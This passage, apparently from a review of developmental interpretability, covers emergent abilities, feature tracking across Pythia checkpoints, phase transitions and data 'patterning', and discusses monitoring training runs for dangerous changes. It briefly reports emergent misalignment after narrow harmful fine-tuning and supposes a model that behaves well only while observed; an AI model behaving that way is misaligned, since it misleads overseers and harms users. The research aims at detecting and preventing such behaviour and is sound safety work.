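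In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues disputed how far this argument goes. They tested intermediate checkpoints on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three improved noticeably only after the training loss had fallen below a certain value.

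This is good evidence that the threshold doesn't come from the metric alone. It is weaker evidence of a sudden event in training, because Du and colleagues compared performance with loss rather than with training time. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a sharp rise in performance over a small range of losses can take many thousands of steps.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested for all-or-nothing learning by comparing small networks trained on addition from different random starts. On sums longer than those in training, their scores fell into separate groups, with some networks succeeding and others failing. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact correctness with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This measure stays high until the network has learned the hardest token, so it can still hide gradual progress on the other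 tokens. Because the study compared different networks, it also doesn't show how quickly any one of them changed.

Even with a fixed metric, researchers need a rule for what counts as a jump. One rule, used by Schaeffer and his co-authors, divides the total range of the scores by the median difference between neighbouring models, and counts a result as emergent if the ratio is above 100. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. The ratio also depends on the number of measurements, so 101 evenly spaced scores would have a ratio of exactly 100 without any jump between them.

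A continuous metric isn't always the better choice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that researchers also have to consider what it means to master a task. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a sudden rise in the number of correct sums is a real change for anyone who relies on them, even if the network improved gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learned internal features with little effect on their performance, and then suddenly mastered the whole task.

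### Following features through pre-training

A sparse dictionary rebuilds a network's internal activity from a small number of learned directions, called features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. Researchers can compare dictionaries from several checkpoints to study when each feature appears and whether it lasts.

It is hard to tell whether features at two different checkpoints are the same. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching separately trained dictionaries is error-prone, because dictionaries that start from different random values learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once, so each feature keeps its identity while its direction and strength change. Xuyang Ge and colleagues used this approach in a 2026 ICLR paper to follow concepts through pre-training, the main phase of a language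 model's training.

In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. They compared Pythia models after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Some features were present throughout but became less important. One that detected the word ending "-ans" had 53% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the third. Features that detected particular tokens gave way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy levelled off, so a plateau in performance doesn't mean that development has stopped. But two or three checkpoints are too few to show whether these features appeared suddenly.

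In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They trained separate dictionaries for four layers at seven checkpoints and matched features that responded to the same tokens. They reported that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps as afterwards.

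How steeply development slows down depends on whether time is measured linearly or logarithmically. Stecher and colleagues counted each token on which a new feature responded as one event. In the smaller model, they found 154,000 events between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and 91,000 from step 10,000 to the end of training. The rate per training step fell by a factor of 25, while the rate per tenfold increase in training time only halved. Some of these events may be matching errors, since any feature without a match counts as new.

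Stecher and colleagues identified about 50 persistent features in each model, which they call the "carrier scaffold". Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5, compared with about 2.9 at the end. The selection method partly explains why so many appeared early. A persistent feature had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, so a feature that first appeared at step 80,000 could not qualify, because it could be present at only three. When Stecher and colleagues required all six, every persistent feature was by definition present at step 1,000.

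The removal experiments are more informative. Removing all the persistent features from the smaller model raised the loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, though the error ranges overlapped a lot. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 respectively. However, almost all of the effect in the smaller model came from 19 features that the researchers could hardly interpret, many of which responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which responded to recognisable patterns such as word endings and connectives, had almost no effect.

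The study also found a gradual change that mattered as much as the early one. By step 1,000, the persistent features already responded to nearly the same tokens as at the end of training, but the directions through which they influenced the network's activity took the rest of training to settle. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, at least as much as when they removed the features altogether. A researcher who examined only the early burst would therefore miss most of what makes these features useful.

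Even the early burst may not be a transition. Stecher and colleagues had no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, so the features could have appeared in one jump, in many small ones or gradually.

The smaller model's last measured layer changed greatly much later in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39, and its largest activation fell from 108 to 15. The largest activation is measured without a dictionary, so the change is not a matching error. The loss kept falling smoothly throughout, which makes this a clear example of a major internal change that the loss curve doesn't show. However, the two checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, and nothing similar happened in the larger model's last measured layer.

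When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random starts, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. They compared the number and types of features but did not test whether individual features appear in the same order each time.

### The order in which skills appear

Liu and colleagues studied the order in which language models learn tasks. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and a combined task was to turn it into "RUNNING". For each model, they used about 20 checkpoints and recorded when accuracy on each task first exceeded 80%.

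The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on letters and words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps and harder reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared the orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, even though the model families had different training data.

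This agreement depends on the threshold. Liu and colleagues also recorded when each model reached 80% of its own best accuracy on a task, and by that measure the average correlation fell to 0.50, and to only 0.08 for one pair. They argue that this relative threshold is misleading, because a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy on a task passes the threshold at 8%, without being able to do the task. That objection is reasonable, but the fixed threshold has a weakness too. Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so two models can seem to agree on the order of tasks that neither learned.

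Their data also bear on whether skills are isolated. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the combined task no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 they learned it before one of the simple tasks, and in 3 before both. This suggests that skills build on one another, but models would tend to learn combined tasks later even if they didn't. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time and hasn't yet passed the threshold on the combined task.

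Stronger evidence of a connection comes from the models' internal activity. Liu and colleagues extracted a vector that represents each task inside the network, and predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Predictions based only on simple tasks had larger errors for every model, so the combined tasks have something in common that their parts don't account for.

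None of this requires the skills to appear suddenly. Liu and colleagues deliberately measured the order in which skills appeared, not how sharply they appeared, because many of the learning curves were noisy or irregular. With about 20 checkpoints per model, they could not have measured how long a fast change took. Their study therefore supports what Hoogland and his co-authors had hoped, that development is similar across models, but it does not support the Hoogland group's claim that development happens in transitions.

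### An early change in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked for a transition in the overall shape of a network's internal activity. At each layer, they measured how far the average activity for one document lies from the average for others, relative to the variation within the document, and how many directions that variation covers. They used these two numbers to place each document and layer on a map.

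The deeper layers of eight fully trained models from five families all fell in the same small region of the map, while those of most of the 156 networks with random weights did not. Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Almost none of its deeper-layer measurements were in that region at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512.

Because a boundary is a threshold, the fraction of positions inside it can jump even if the positions move smoothly. Song and colleagues' second measure, which doesn't have this problem, describes how strongly the movement from one layer to the next depends on the movement before it. It also changed abruptly, dropping to almost zero between steps 256 and 512. A third measure, the rate at which the paths of different documents converge from layer to layer, rose from about zero to positive without a jump.

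Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition, but Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so the public data can't show whether it took 10 steps or 200. On Song and colleagues' logarithmic axis, these 256 steps look as long as the last 71,500 steps of training. Their study also followed only one training run. The other trained models reach a similar final state, but they may not get there in the same way.

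If the change is a transition, it is a large one, since it affects the deeper half of the network. Researchers would still need other methods to determine which circuits or skills formed.

### Generalisation as an alternative focus

Kosoy's view that generalisation should be central to the agenda avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't depend on the number of transitions. She argued in her review that methods for aligning AI systems have to generalise correctly from limited data and computation, so researchers need to know under what conditions that happens. She added that a universal enough theory of generalisation might help to infer human values from human behaviour, since people also acquire their behaviour by learning. SLT's formula for a Bayesian learner's error on new data would be a starting point, but it still lacks a link to SGD.

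John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took the opposite view in a comment on the agenda, saying that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold the case for transitions by presenting them as a way to organise interpretability. He argued that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for people to extrapolate its behaviour, but that this extrapolation fails at a transition. In his view, transitions therefore matter for safety even if most of a network's structure forms gradually.

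His argument would make transitions worth detecting even if there were too few to explain the whole network, but it helps less if there are too many. In the quantization model, the overall loss is easy to extrapolate even while rare skills appear suddenly, so tracking it would give no warning of them.

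## Detecting and steering changes during training for safety

Wentworth's point that extrapolation fails at transitions matters for safety because developers can't test a model for every problem at every training step. They test periodically and assume that between tests the model will stay much the same or keep changing in the same direction. The last test is a poor guide after a sudden change, so developers most need monitoring to catch sudden changes.

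Wentworth called his version of the case hand-wavy, but an example makes it more concrete. Suppose developers test a model every 1,000 steps and plan to stop training if it succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time. If the success rate rises by one percentage point per test, they have ten tests to prepare as it goes from 10% to 20%. If it jumps from 2% to 90% within 200 steps, they first detect the problem when the model is already far past the limit.

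*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to LLC estimation by proponents of the method, makes the stronger claim that most of the risk lies in sudden, unwanted changes. These include changes in a model's values or capabilities during training and changes in its behaviour in response to input. Comparing checkpoints can't directly catch the second kind, because the input doesn't change the parameters.

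Wentworth's argument explains why a detector would be valuable, not whether anyone can build one. For developmental interpretability to provide it, four conditions have to hold:

- Dangerous traits form in changes that researchers can detect.
- The signal comes early enough.
- Researchers can tell what changed.
- Someone can do something about it that works.

Detection has worked best for structures that researchers already knew how to recognise, such as the induction circuit, which is harmless. Identifying what changed is harder when the structure is new, and it matters because most changes are harmless. Suppose a training run contains 1,000 detectable changes, two of them dangerous. If researchers recognise both dangerous changes but mistake 5% of the others for dangerous, they will raise about 52 alarms, about 50 of them false.

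### Seeing a transition before it happens

In the comments on the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could find the conditions for a transition before it happens. In grokking, for example, this would mean looking at a network and seeing the algorithm it will learn. He suspected that an algorithm may start forming in a network long before it has much effect on the output. Performance jumps only once the algorithm is nearly right, so a method that detects the change at that point misses most of the process.

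Daniel Murfet found this reasonable but had no strong opinion. He said that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition, and that in the toy model of superposition the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier than performance did that a transition was under way. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. He guessed that researchers can learn what they need about the structure by studying the transition itself, without going back through training step by step.

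Even if that guess is right, it helps more with explaining a change than with preventing it. Samin also asked whether being able to foresee transitions would help make AI systems more capable, but Murfet replied without addressing that question.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC) to be "largely retrospective". Researchers detect transitions and match them to known events after training has finished, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

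Grokking is the clearest case of an early internal signal, but it has the same limitation. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network performs modular addition. They then used this to define a progress measure, a number that tracks how far the mechanism has formed, and calculated it for earlier checkpoints. The general mechanism had grown gradually while accuracy on new sums was still close to chance. The measure would have given an observer plenty of warning, but Nanda and colleagues could define it only because they had the finished network.

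Working backwards also makes it easy to find a meaningless signal. Suppose researchers track 100 unrelated quantities, each with a 5% chance of moving noticeably in the period before a transition. On average, five will do so by accident, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose the quantity, the sampler settings and the alarm threshold in advance, apply them to a new training run, and count the missed transitions and false alarms.

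Some methods can already forecast abilities before they appear, though they don't use the LLC. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models by training them further on a small dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how the size of this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the result to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Someone has to name the ability beforehand, so the method can't be used to predict abilities that nobody has thought of.

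### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a dangerous change that can happen during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can save checkpoints close together and see how quickly the change happens.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines whether the phenomenon is robust. Its experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and save a checkpoint every five steps, so the checkpoints are much closer together than the public ones for Pythia-1.4B around that model's early change.

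The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small add-on called an adapter. In its simplest form, the adapter adds to a weight matrix W a multiple of the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + s · b aᵀ

The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, b is the direction in which it changes the layer's output, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter therefore learns only a and b for this layer. Researchers can compare b at successive checkpoints to see whether its direction changes gradually or within a few steps. The study also uses a larger adapter, with 32 such pairs of vectors per matrix, to check whether the pattern depends on using only one pair.

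Each model goes through three consecutive phases of fine-tuning, in one of two orders, to test for hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on how it got there. For example, very pure water can stay liquid when cooled below its freezing point, but ice melts when warmed above it. If fine-tuned models behaved similarly, undoing the misalignment could take more training than causing it did, or could leave traces. Developers who detected the change would then do better to return to an earlier checkpoint than to train the bad behaviour away.

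Barez and colleagues report that certain features in a model's internal activity are associated with emergent misalignment and have sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which internal activity measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards.

Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, such as flattery or malice. Changes in these traits during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the matching vectors. Developers can compare training examples with a vector before fine-tuning to find those likely to cause the trait, or use the vector during fine-tuning to limit it.

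Persona vectors provide better evidence for early detection than anything yet available for the LLC, because they track traits that people want to prevent. But a persona vector is built from a description of the trait, so someone has to suspect the trait first. The method also works whether or not the trait appears suddenly, so transitions matter less for this kind of monitoring than Wentworth's argument suggests.

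### The objection that dangerous traits are diffuse

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) explains the theory through an imagined conversation between a curious questioner and a half-expert. A sceptical commenter expected a network to learn the behaviours people really care about across a large share of its parameters, either gradually or through a huge number of tiny transitions that average out. If that is right, a detector would have no single event to find.

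The sceptic also thought the experiments so far did little to show that the theory is useful, because researchers who want to know when a small transformer acquires an ability can test its checkpoints for it. The theory would have to help where testing isn't possible, for instance with a model that behaves well only because it is being observed.

The sceptic also doubted that transitions are sharp, because all the known ones seemed to take up at least about 5% of training on a logarithmic time axis. In a run of 100,000 steps, 5% of that axis corresponds to the step count growing by a factor of about 1.8, so a change of that length that started at step 10,000 would end at about step 17,800. This also weakens the worry behind Wentworth's argument, because developers who test every 1,000 steps would have seven or eight chances to notice such a change.

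One of the agenda's co-authors replied that the concerns about transitions were fair and that the refined LLC was the programme's main response. The refined LLC only partly addresses these concerns, because it helps only if the trait involves some components or data more than others.

The co-author also pointed to his mid-2023 argument, based on the free energy formula, that there should be stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He and his colleagues later found one such stage in a language model and two in transformers trained on linear regression. He had predicted that this type of stage should occur somewhere, but not when a change would occur in a particular run.

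His main defence of the theory didn't depend on transitions. Even if developers train a model to a low loss and discard any version that scores badly on safety tests, many different parameter settings will pass, and some may behave badly in situations that neither the training data nor the tests cover. The LLC can distinguish between solutions with the same loss, so it might help to show which of them training will favour.

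The sceptic accepted that generalisation matters but wanted to see a practical result. They said that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would change their mind.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet have since tried to use the theory to control what a network learns. They call this problem *patterning*, which means finding training data that make a network generalise in a chosen way. They use susceptibilities, which measure how each small shift in the data affects each component. Once researchers know these, they can work backwards from the change they want to the shift that should produce it.

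Let dμ be a list of small changes in the components' responses, and dh a list of small changes in the weight of each pattern in the data. Apart from a constant factor, the susceptibilities form a table χ that connects the two:

dμ = χ dh

To go backwards, Wang and Murfet use the pseudoinverse χ⁺, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired response:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

In the earlier example with two heads, A and B had susceptibilities of −0.02 and +0.03 for repeats, and +0.02 and −0.03 for word endings. Suppose researchers want to change A's response by −0.002 and B's by +0.003. They could raise the weight of repeats by 0.1, or raise repeats by 0.05 and lower endings by 0.05. The pseudoinverse gives the second solution because its changes have a smaller sum of squares.

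Reweighting the data cannot achieve every target. In this example, any change to the two patterns moves the heads in opposite directions, so no reweighting can raise both responses. In a real network, a target may be reachable but respond only weakly to the data. If the response is ten times weaker, the data have to change ten times as much, which makes the formula less reliable because it assumes small changes.

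### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used the two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. The second principal component of its susceptibilities separates the induction circuit from the other heads, and repeated patterns from word endings. According to the formula, changing the weight of the tokens at the "repeated patterns" end should strengthen or weaken the circuit.

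They used the finished model to calculate this component for each token, then trained new models in which the tokens with the strongest scores counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much towards the loss. They trained each version four times, for up to about 20,000 steps per run.

With a weight of 0, the induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the correct tokens. The normal models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

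Blocking the circuit also changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the models with normal weights had the lowest loss, so even the versions with stronger induction heads were worse overall.

The experiment confirms that the measurements pick out data that matter for the circuit. But it isn't surprising that a network fails to learn a rule for repeats when repeats no longer count, and a simple search for repeated pairs of tokens might have worked just as well. The method also needed a finished model that already had the circuit, so to use it on a dangerous structure, developers would first have to train a model that contains that structure.

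### Choosing between two rules with the same loss

Wang and Murfet's second experiment deals with the problem the agenda's co-author described, in which solutions with the same loss generalise differently. The task, taken from a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correct, but "())(" is not, even though it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.

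The training data leave out all sequences like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are nested wrongly. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a network that counts would accept them. Li and colleagues found that separately trained networks mostly learned one rule or the other.

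Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other:

1. They took 30 of Li and colleagues' transformers, which had two or three layers with four attention heads each, and measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training examples.
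2. They compared the three networks that checked nesting most reliably with the three that did so least.
3. They looked at the examples with the largest differences and found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening brackets for most of their length.
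4. They generated thousands of new sequences of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrect sequences in the training data.

Both rules reject all of the added sequences, so the new data give a network no direct evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured change in LLC | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
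|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Favour counting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Favour nesting | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" data worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" data also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making nesting simpler, when it was supposed to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes, which replaced about two-thirds of the original incorrect sequences, were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

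This is the strongest evidence so far that researchers can use the LLC to influence how a network generalises. The measurements revealed useful examples that a person might not have thought of, and changing the data affected the network's behaviour on sequences it never saw in training.

The size of the effect fits the Bayesian account less well. The training set has 200,000 sequences, so if the LLCs of the two rules differed by 1, the posterior would favour the simpler rule by about 200,000 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. A difference of 0.1 would still give odds of more than 3 to 1. The original and "almost equal" data both produced a mixture of the two rules. On the Bayesian account, the LLCs would have to be almost exactly equal in both cases. It is more likely that SGD favours the same rule as the posterior, but to a different degree.

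The task is meant to teach nesting, but pushing networks towards the wrong rule succeeded every time, while pushing them towards nesting raised the average accuracy only to about one half. This difference also matters for safety. Wang and Murfet think it arises because "almost nested" sequences are rare in the original data, so adding them has more effect. They could measure the two rules only because they had examples of networks that used each, and a test that distinguished them.

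### Acting during a training run

Wang and Murfet hope to apply the method to alignment by making unwanted solutions more complex. In the cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues, for example, the network could learn to head for the corner because that policy is simpler than finding the cheese. Training examples that raise the LLC of the corner policy might prevent this. Wang and Murfet also suggest constraints, such as requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. They say the link between their measurements and safe behaviour needs more research.

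Filtering the training data is a simpler way to intervene, and researchers have tested it on much larger models. Barez and colleagues recount that O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing texts that served as stand-ins for knowledge about biological hazards. The models didn't acquire the knowledge, and fine-tuning them to bring it out was difficult. The researchers didn't need to measure how the network developed.

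Filtering works less well when nobody can identify the texts responsible. Wang and Murfet note that a pattern can be spread across many examples, so removing the obvious ones may leave the pattern in place or affect others. Removing data can also backfire. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of what remained.

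In tests so far of filtering and patterning, developers change the data at the start and don't respond to anything that happens during training. To act on a transition, they would need to monitor a chosen quantity, decide in advance what range is acceptable, and change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint when the quantity leaves that range. They would then have to check that the problem does not come back. Barez and colleagues found studies of the individual steps but no published system that combines them at scale.

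One obstacle is the amount of computation required. For the two-layer model, measuring the susceptibilities needed to draw one map of the network took almost three times as much computation as the whole training run, and the induction experiment took about 500 times as much. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters, while the computation needed to measure one checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model 100 times larger, one map would then take about 3% as much computation as the training run, provided that the number of components to measure stays the same.

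They also think that short interventions might be enough. In an embryo, a small chemical change at the right time can determine what a cell becomes. If networks are similar, developers could change the training data only while a structure is forming, then go back to the original data. To do this, they would need to know when the structure starts to form, which brings back Samin's question.
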